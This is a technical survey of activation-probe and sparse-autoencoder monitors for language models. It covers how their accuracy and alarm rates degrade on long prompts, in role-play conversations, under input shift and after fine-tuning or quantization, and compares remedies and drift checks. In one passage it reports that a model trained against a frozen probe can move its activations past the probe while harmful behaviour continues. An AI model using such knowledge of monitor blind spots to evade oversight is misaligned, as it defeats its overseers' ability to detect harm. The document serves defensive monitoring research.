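Monitors that don't average over tokens can also fail on long prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a monitor that compares activations at a prompt's last token with those of 50 stored examples from each class. On long prompts, its AUROC for detecting harmful content was 0.554, barely better than chance. Using long stored examples and reading activations at several points along the prompt raised it to 0.828. Matching examples to the prompt's length is similar to comparing new data with reference data from the same season in drift detection.

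The benchmark in *LongGuard* (2026) can help show why a monitor fails on long inputs. One set of tests surrounds a short harmful sample with neutral text, which shrinks the harmful share of the input. The other repeats the harmful sample to reach the same length. If the monitor fails only on the first set, dilution is the likely cause. If it fails on both, length itself is part of the problem, and changing how the monitor combines token scores may not be enough.

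### A "factuality" direction that reverses

A probe can also fail when it reads a single, well-chosen token. Lampinen and colleagues fitted their "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, as follows:

1. A language model wrote yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was right, and the researchers checked the results by hand.
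2. They added the answer "Yes" to each question and recorded the activations at that token, then did the same with "No".
3. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was factually right.
4. They chose the layer that worked best on the remaining questions, both on their own and after the prompts they planned to study.

The rewriting in step 1 makes "Yes" right as often as "No", so the probe can't succeed by learning to favor one word. Recording both answers shows how the model represents an answer it wouldn't have given.

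The direction that reversed after the "opposite day" prompt was the first one the researchers fitted. It may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To separate the two, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled according to the facts, and fitted a new direction, which they used for the main experiments.

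They summarised the results with a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

For example, if the right answers to two questions score 2 and 1.5, and the wrong answers score −1 and 0.5, the gaps are 3 and 1, and the margin is their sum, 4. If the right and wrong answers to each question swap scores, the margin is −4. One large positive gap can hide several small reversals, so an owner who uses the margin should also count the questions whose gap is negative.

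Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive and roughly steady in both. For questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative, meaning the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

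The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on generic factual questions fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations. It fell from 86% to 36% on questions about consciousness, and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras. The question sets may have been small, since the consciousness percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions.

The reversal appeared in every layer from which the researchers could reliably read factuality. It also appeared when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying a script. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. That is a reason to repeat such tests on each larger model instead of relying on results from a small one.

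### Role play, or a direction that never meant factuality

Lampinen and colleagues favor a role-play interpretation, in which the model's representations change to suit the character it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which the user had explicitly asked for as a story, changed the scores very little. Both contexts contained unusual claims, but the model made them as its own only in the argument.

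Alternatively, the direction might always have marked the answer that best fits the conversation so far, rather than factuality. In a short exchange about science, that answer is usually the true one, so the training questions can't separate the two. Adding opposite-day prompts rules out one alternative meaning, but not this one. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a direction that correlates with factuality in some contexts may not have that meaning in others.

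A probe that appears to have learned truth may have learned something else as well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near zero, so true statements that a city is not in some country scored as false. These early probes had partly learned whether a sentence contained "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

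Changing the instructions can also make a probe less accurate. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original one. In some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse on statements that followed it.

Other evidence suggests that role play need not change a truth probe's scores much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and the model adopted the identity in every test. False claims that the figure would have believed, such as the existence of an ether that carries light, scored slightly higher than false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected, but they didn't reach the range of true statements. Giving the model up to 32 biographical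 questions and answers in character also had little effect.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues scored complete statements in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues scored yes/no answers in the model's turn. That difference alone probably doesn't explain it, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn didn't significantly change their results. Their prompts also assigned a role at the start, whereas in the chakras conversation the model makes increasingly strange claims over many turns. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may also track how plausible a statement is. Running each study's probe on the other's conversations would help identify the cause.

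*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models contain both general and domain-specific truth directions. This would explain why some probes work across many subjects and others fail on a new one. It also means that a probe's success on geography or science is weak evidence that it will work in a conversation on a different subject.

The remedy depends on which interpretation is correct. If the direction merely correlated with truth, training the probe on more varied data might find a better one. If role play reorganizes how the model represents truth, one fixed direction may not work in every conversation, however good the data.

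### What a canary set would have missed

These results suggest that a canary set of generic science questions would not have revealed the problem, although the study didn't test this. Suppose an owner copies the chakras conversation near its end, adds 100 such questions one at a time, and scores the right and wrong answers to each. Most of the right answers would still score higher, so the probe would pass the check even though it ranks the answers about chakras backwards. This is an extreme case of the local drift that detectors struggled with in benchmarks.

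The generic questions may also look more stable than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the layer partly for its results on those questions after the conversations. Questions about the model's identity might have given some warning, since Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 63% in the chakras conversation.

The margin for generic questions can even move in the opposite direction from the margin for the topic that matters. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange in which the user asks the model to review its earlier answers and the model criticizes them. The margin for questions about chakras partly recovered, though it stayed below zero, while the margin for generic questions fell. An owner who watched only the generic questions would have thought the probe was getting worse when it was improving on chakras.

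A better canary set would include questions about the subject of the conversation. For a sample of live conversations, the owner could have a language model write balanced questions, as in step 1, and a person check the answers. This is feasible for a few dozen conversations a week, but not for all of them. It also requires agreed answers, which exist for chemistry but are harder to find for questions about a model's consciousness. Where there are no agreed answers, it would be safer not to rely on the probe in long role plays.

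### Probes that hold up on new inputs

Some changes in input do little harm to a probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect when an agent has encountered instructions hidden in its data. Probes trained only in English worked well in Chinese, and vice versa.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained truth probes on plain text and tested them on statements in a chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for the smaller Qwen 3 8B, compared with about 0.98 for probes trained on the chat format. For Llama, the probes transferred only in deeper layers, and at layers 24 to 30 they did no better than chance. The change of format also shifted all scores by a constant amount, so a threshold set on plain text could be badly wrong in chat.

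Choosing which part of the activations a probe uses can make it more robust. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had models judge whether programs were correct and trained probes to predict when the judgment was right. An ordinary probe on Qwen3-Coder had an AUROC of 0.76 on programs in the language it was trained on and 0.67 on those in another. The AUROC of a second probe, which used only a six-dimensional part of the activations that controls the model's verdict, fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. The researchers found this part by copying values from one run into another and checking whether the verdict changed to match.

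The small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result, since probes on random six-dimensional parts scored between 0.48 and 0.61. But Campos and colleagues found no consistent advantage on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The method also failed when the change in tasks was larger. Qwen3-Coder probes trained on programming puzzles all scored below 0.49, no better than guessing, on practical tasks that use software libraries.

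*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries a different remedy, describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. When moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, a probe on these similarities had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for a standard probe. On a safety classification task, the two were about equal, at 0.779 and 0.783.

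*Legible Failures* (2026) used a frozen probe to detect when a model mixed up facts given in its prompt. The probe did better than the model's own confidence on all six models tested, by an average of 0.10, when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of competing information changed. This is a good reason to prefer the probe to the model's confidence, but it doesn't prove that the probe stayed as accurate as before, since both may have become worse.

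How well a probe transfers to new kinds of conversation also depends on the concept it detects. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) finds that training on some kinds of conversation carries over almost fully to others for high-stakes requests, less for harmful ones, and least for a concept the paper calls "instruction". A probe for harmful requests therefore may not transfer as well as a published probe for high-stakes ones.

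A probe that partly transfers to new inputs may still be too weak to use. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe to recognise the steps just before a robot-control model fails. Its AUROC was 0.97 when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, as in the training data, but 0.69 when the image shifted around instead. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the training and test runs began from the same positions. Even with a threshold set on normal runs, the probe averaged 3.3 warnings per normal run.

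Small differences in arithmetic between computers seem to matter little when the text is the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those reading prompts tolerated changes in numerical precision and in the number of prompts processed together. Responses are less stable. In a common low-precision format, changing the number of prompts processed together changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of cases. If a canary set tests a probe on responses, the owner should therefore store the responses as well as the prompts. Otherwise, the model may write different text each time, and a change in the scores could come from the text instead of the probe.

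## When a model update breaks a probe

A model update can also break a probe, because the new version produces different activations for the same prompts. Classical drift detection has no close counterpart, because the features in a data stream usually keep their meaning. A column of transaction amounts still holds amounts after fraudsters change tactics, but the meaning of the 500th activation in a layer depends on the weights that produce it.

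The nearest classical case is a replaced sensor. *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (2017) considers sensor networks in which engineers install new sensors before the old ones wear out. While both sets are running, its method learns a map from the new readings to the old ones. Once the old sensors fail, the map reconstructs their readings, so the old model stays usable. The owner of a language model can create such an overlap at any time by running the same prompts through the old and new versions, but the map is harder to find because an update can mix thousands of activations together.

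Suppose a layer's activations have only two dimensions. Benign prompts average (0, 0), harmful ones average (2, 0), and the probe's weights are (1, 0), so the average harmful prompt scores 2. If an update rotates every vector by 30 degrees, the harmful average moves to (1.73, 1) and scores 1.73. If it rotates them by 90 degrees, the harmful average moves to (0, 2) and scores 0, the same as the benign average. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would then work as well as the old one did, because the rotation destroyed no information.

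### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan measured how often real updates do such damage. He trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and retested them after twelve kinds of update. The four monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data and "refusal-compliance". Despite its name, the last one predicts whether an alarming prompt is really unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Duan trained five probes for each monitor at each of six layers. Three of the updates were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of probe and update, or "cells".

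Five of the updates were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on called an adapter. One adapter was for general instruction following, one for safe behavior and one for removing private data. Duan tested each one both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights, for six updates in all. The seventh was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model, a method called QLoRA.

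| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Separate and merged adapters broke almost exactly the same probes, so the damage came from the fine-tuning, not from how the adapter was attached. Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the QLoRA figure comes from a safety adapter alone, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters with different purposes, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

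The monitors differed just as much. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 8% of cells for refusal-compliance, 21% for high-stakes situations, 36% for harmful requests and 57% for private data. A third of each monitor's cells involve quantization, which did almost no harm. For fine-tuning alone, the rate works out to between 82% and 86% for private data and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

Part of this gap comes from the probes' different starting scores. Before the updates, the private-data probes had a median AUROC of 0.85 and the refusal-compliance probes had 0.99. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, moving the two classes 20% closer together lowers an AUROC of 0.85 by about 0.05 but an AUROC of 0.99 by only about 0.02. The private-data probes also lost more of the separation between classes, a median of roughly 32% compared with 8% for the refusal-compliance probes. Duan suggests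 that the model may represent private data along directions in which its activations vary little, and notes that two of the seven fine-tunings retrained how the model handles such data.

AUROC also understates the loss at strict thresholds. Across all updates, the harmful-request probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model. A different training recipe might do much more or much less damage. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is more reliable, since it appeared in both models and at every cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07.

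### Checking whether the signal moved or disappeared

A frozen probe would fail in the same way whether an update moved the signal or erased it. To tell which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost AUROC came back:

recovery = (AUROC of new probe − AUROC of frozen probe) / (original AUROC − AUROC of frozen probe)

If a probe's score falls from 0.85 to 0.75 after an update and a new probe reaches 0.848, the new probe has regained 0.098 of the 0.10 lost, a recovery of 0.98. The median recovery in Duan's test was also 0.98. If fine-tuning had erased the signal, a new probe would have done little better than the frozen one. So in most cases the updated model still distinguished harmful prompts from benign ones, but along a different direction.

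Refitting a probe doesn't always require new labels. An update doesn't change whether a prompt is harmful, so the owner can run the original training prompts through the new model and refit the probe with the old labels. A probe that predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse, needs new labels because the new model may behave differently on the same prompts.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model to lower a frozen probe's score can also make the probe stop working, because the model can learn to move its activations past the probe's boundary while its harmful behavior continues.

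### The claim that one degree is enough

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure, but they simulated the updates. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the last-token activations of two small Qwen models, scaled every vector to length 1, and added artificial drift. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence.

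If a model update adds noise to a probe's scores, the probe may be wrong with high confidence, because the noise can push a score well past the decision boundary. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates the error rate from the number of low-confidence predictions, would miss many of these errors.

The size of the simulated change is less plausible. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as about 1 degree, but their main simulation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. In so many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the original vector, which has length 1, so the angle between the original and new vectors is about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. The angle would be about 1 degree if the noise vector's total length were 0.02.

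Sahoo and colleagues also tested a shift that moves every vector the same distance in one fixed direction. This adds nearly the same amount to every score, so it should barely affect the ranking. Yet they report an AUROC near chance for this version too, at the largest shifts. Their explanation doesn't account for the collapse either. They assume a typical score of 1 and score noise of about 0.6, which would reverse about 5% of predictions, not half. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its figures. The researchers also warn in an appendix that real updates may produce a different kind of drift.

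### Large rotations that do little harm

Real updates can move activations about as far as that noise did and still have almost no effect on a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's R1 model.

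In the reasoning models, the activations for a given prompt moved by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, and the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 30 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010 on new types of prompt from the same collection, and by −0.015 to +0.042 on prompts from another source. In the chat versions, the AUROC hardly fell.

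The difference probably comes from how the activations move. Random noise moves each prompt's activations in a different direction, while an update tends to move those of similar prompts together. A probe's output also changes only when activations move along its weight vector w. If rotation were the only change and each class formed a round cloud, a probe would keep a fraction of the separation between classes equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, or 82% to 86% for these reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output.

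These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan used the same prompts for the refusal-compliance monitor, which was the most stable of the four. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over six layers. In 18 comparisons across public model updates, Shire and Kim found that AUROC changed by less than 0.006, even where the share of benign prompts the probe flagged had moved far from its target. Fine-tuning is a good reason to retest a probe, but it doesn't show that the probe has failed.

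### Predicting which probes will fail

In Tsatsos's eight comparisons, the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC. Duan did better by training a model to predict losses from facts available before the update, such as its type, the layer, the monitor and how widely the probe separated the two classes. Duan compared this model with lookup tables of average past losses. For a type of update that neither had seen, the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table. For an unfamiliar language model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a gap too small to meet Duan's criterion for success.

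Retesting the 30% of probes with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than other ways of choosing which probes to retest. But a probe owner who has stored labelled prompts has little need for such predictions. Running the prompts through the updated model once gives the activations at every layer, which is enough to retest every probe that uses those prompts. The predictions are more useful for comparing planned updates before training.

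### Features that respond to different inputs

Some researchers read concepts with a *sparse autoencoder* instead of a probe. This network learns thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a small number of them. People then assign a feature a meaning based on the texts that activate it. This assignment is also a concept mapping, and a model update can break it.

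Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and used 100 at a time. Changing both the text and the model raised the share of variation the autoencoders failed to explain by only 7 to 8 percentage points, and most of that came from the change of text. By this measure, the base models' features still describe the chat models well.

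However, the features were often active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose base and chat activations differed most, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between about 18 and 67. The overlap was probably higher on the other tokens.

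Galichin and colleagues then looked at refusal in Gemma-2-2B. From each version of the model, base and chat, they picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Only five features were in both sets. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the direction built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features in new circumstances.

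A feature label such as "harmful request" may need checking after an update even if the autoencoder still rebuilds activations accurately. The owner can keep the autoencoder fixed and compare which texts activate each monitored feature before and after the update. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses fixed autoencoders in this way so that any change in their output must come from the language model.

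### Realigning activations without labels

An owner who no longer has the labelled prompts can try the remedy used for replaced sensors:

1. Collect several hundred unlabelled prompts.
2. Run them through the old and new models, and record both sets of activations at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation vector into something close to the old one.
4. Score new inputs with w·(Aa) + b, where a is the new activation vector.

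Since w·(Aa) equals (Aᵀw)·a, the owner can calculate the new weights Aᵀw once, and the probe then takes no more compute to run than before. In the 90-degree rotation example, A turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0), and the new weights are (0, 1), the same as the refitted probe's.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. In 105, the probe hadn't lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. That standard was lenient, but the typical result was much better. The private-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing old and new activations correctly.

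Realignment doesn't always work this well. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of probes across several stages of training, in which realignment recovered much of the lost performance but sometimes did worse than leaving the probe alone.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, tested the same idea on a harder problem, moving probes between six models from four families. They fitted the map on 600 neutral sentences using *orthogonal Procrustes*, which allows only rotations and reflections. On three tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the new model. These probes used a simple direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

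More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well, even when Alpman and Altun fitted the maps on 20,000 sentences. These maps stretch some directions and shrink others, which distorts the direction the probe uses. A close fit on neutral text is therefore not evidence that the probe still works.

The probes also transferred less well when the label depended on the model's behavior. In one task, the probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The simple probes had an AUROC of 0.78 when trained on the new model but 0.71 when transferred from another model. Logistic regression had 0.82 and 0.62. One reason is that the models changed their answers on different prompts, so labels from one model were often wrong for another.

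Alpman and Altun recommend retraining when the labelled texts are still available. In their results, a moved probe was only about as good as one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. Realignment makes most sense when an owner has lost the labelled data or isn't allowed to use it.

### Probes anchored to reference examples

Another approach is to design the probe so that updates affect it less. The anchored probes from the previous section measure an input's similarity to each reference example as an angle:

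angle to an anchor = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

Here u and v are the activation vectors of the input and the anchor. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of how many activations the model has. If an update rotates all vectors together, the angles stay the same, as long as the owner recomputes the anchors' vectors with the new model.

Bakker and Louizos repeated Duan's experiment with such probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They trained the probes on the XSTest prompts, then fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the average loss in AUROC, in percentage points, across four fine-tuning setups for each model.

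| Model | Standard probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The standard probes did much worse here than Duan's refusal-compliance probes, although both used the same prompts. A monitor that looked stable in one study can be fragile under a different fine-tuning recipe.

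The six-layer anchored probes were clearly the most robust, but anchoring may not be the main reason. The single-layer anchored probe did worse than the standard probe on the larger model, so combining layers could account for much of the benefit. A standard probe trained on all six layers would be a fairer comparison. The rotation argument doesn't explain the result either, because the probes in the table kept the old model's anchor vectors. Recomputing those vectors with the updated model often helped the single-layer probes, but it made little difference to the six-layer probes or made them worse.

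Anchored probes can also be transferred between unrelated models. In a safety-monitoring task, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model using only labels from the other models, and the probes kept an average of 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Alpman and Altun found that their rotations transferred probes more accurately, with a median AUROC of about 0.82 on four tasks, compared with 0.71 for anchored probes of the same kind.

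Sometimes the transfer failed completely. Anchored probes trained on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the model's activations did contain information that the transferred probes failed to detect. The owner could discover this failure only by testing the transferred probes on labelled examples from the new model.

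## Checking a probe's alarm rate after an update

After an update, a probe can start flagging many more benign prompts, or stop flagging most of the harmful ones, while its AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim measured how often public model updates cause this and compared several ways to detect it, including a classical drift test and two simple checks designed for probes.

### What updates did to a frozen threshold

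Shire and Kim trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a separate group of 1,000 or 5,000 benign prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without refitting anything. They measured the false-positive and detection rates before and after the update on other benign and harmful prompts. Only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts reach the threshold, so the result depends heavily on which prompts are in the group. They therefore averaged the results over 1,000 different ways of dividing the benign prompts between setting and testing the threshold.

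The study's main results cover 18 combinations of an update and a collection of prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. The table shows seven of the 18.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
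| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to Instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The factor of 17.4 is an average of many ratios, so it differs from 15.12/1.01.) A service with 100,000 benign prompts a day would go from about 1,000 daily false alarms to about 15,000. Detection also rose, as it did in all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, because a probe that flags more prompts of every kind also catches more harmful ones.

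In the last row, the probe almost stopped flagging benign prompts, and it caught 37% of harmful ones instead of 74%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 cells, too little to be a useful warning.

Nine of the cells start from a base model, and the false-positive rate doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly start from a model that already follows instructions, and the rate doubled or halved in only three. The first group also used raw text prompts, while the second mostly used each model's chat format, so these results don't establish that later updates are safer.

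The part of the prompt that the probe reads may matter as well. After the Llama 3 Instruct update, the false-positive rate doubled when the probe averaged activations over the user's message, but halved when it used the last position in the formatted prompt. Shire and Kim chose the layer again for the last-position probe, so the position may not be the only cause. Either way, an owner can't tell from the name of the update whether the rate will rise or fall.

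Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. After 25 training steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across layers. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the factor was about 10. Longer training did not make this worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts toward the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, however.

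False alarms can rise most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After the Mistral update in the first row, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%. Tsatsos found a similar rise using each probe's default threshold, a score of zero. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful on four base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models made from them, even though their AUROCs had barely changed.

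### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of them. The table shows the false-positive rate if an update changes the mean or the standard deviation. The last column gives D, the gap that the KS test measures.

| New mean | New standard deviation | False-positive rate | D |
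|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.4% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.8% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.23 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to double or halve the alarm rate, because so few benign scores lie beyond the threshold. Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to shifts. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations multiplies a 5% rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8. This fits Shire and Kim's results for a 5% target, where the rate doubled in five of the 18 cells and halved in one. A looser threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the rate still rose fivefold in the worst cell.

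D is a poor guide to the damage. It is largest in the fifth row, where the false-positive rate has hardly changed because the higher mean and narrower spread nearly cancel out at the probe's threshold. A shift of 0.1 also does little harm, but its D of 0.04 exceeds the KS test's critical value of 0.027 for two samples of 5,000.

The same arithmetic shows why the AUROC stays put. Tsatsos gives a formula for it when the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread:

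AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The Mistral base-to-Instruct cell has an AUROC of 0.917, which corresponds to a d of 1.96. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, d and the AUROC don't change, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15% and detection rises from 36% to 82%. The measured detection rates were 40% before the update and 79% after. In the cell where detection collapsed, lowering every score by 0.94 standard deviations reduces detection from 70% to 33%, compared with measured rates of 74% and 37%. A uniform shift would therefore produce nearly all of the damage in these two cells.

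Other cells also need the change in spread. Shire and Kim's *two-moment model* uses both the mean and the standard deviation, which are the "two moments" in its name. It converts each benign prompt's old score into a predicted new one:

predicted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. With a new mean of 0.5 and a new standard deviation of 1.1, an old score of 2.0 becomes 2.7, which is above the threshold. The predicted false-positive rate is the fraction of predicted scores that reach the threshold.

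Shire and Kim tested the two-moment model on the nine updates in the mostly instruction-following group, at seven layers each. Its predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of these 63 cases, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift in the mean. Many of the cases were easy to predict because the rate had hardly moved. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was within that factor of the real change in 17 and the simpler model in nine. The two-moment model uses the post-update scores of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts, so it explains a change in the rate after an update but can't forecast it beforehand.

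### Comparing five checks

After an update, an owner can run stored benign prompts through the new model and score them with the old probe. The *direct recount* counts how many now reach the threshold. The *estimated-rate check* uses a normal curve instead:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update.
2. For each version, calculate the share of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation that lies above the threshold.
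3. Divide the new share by the old one.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

For a new mean of 0.5 and a new standard deviation of 1.1, the result is 4.8, so the check raises an alarm. For a shift of 0.1 alone, the result is 1.3, which doesn't trigger an alarm.

Shire and Kim compared these two checks with a KS test on the stored scores, with average thresholded confidence (ATC) and with a rule based on AUROC. The comparison covers 156 layer cells, one for each layer they examined in the nine cells that start from a base model. Each layer cell had 1,000 stored benign prompts. It counted as damaged if the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or at least halved. On average, 103 of the 156 were damaged.

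| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| KS test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Direct recount | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| ATC | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The KS test missed the fewest damaged cells, but it flagged about 24 of the 53 undamaged ones, compared with five or six for the estimated rate and the recount. An owner who reset the threshold after every KS alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

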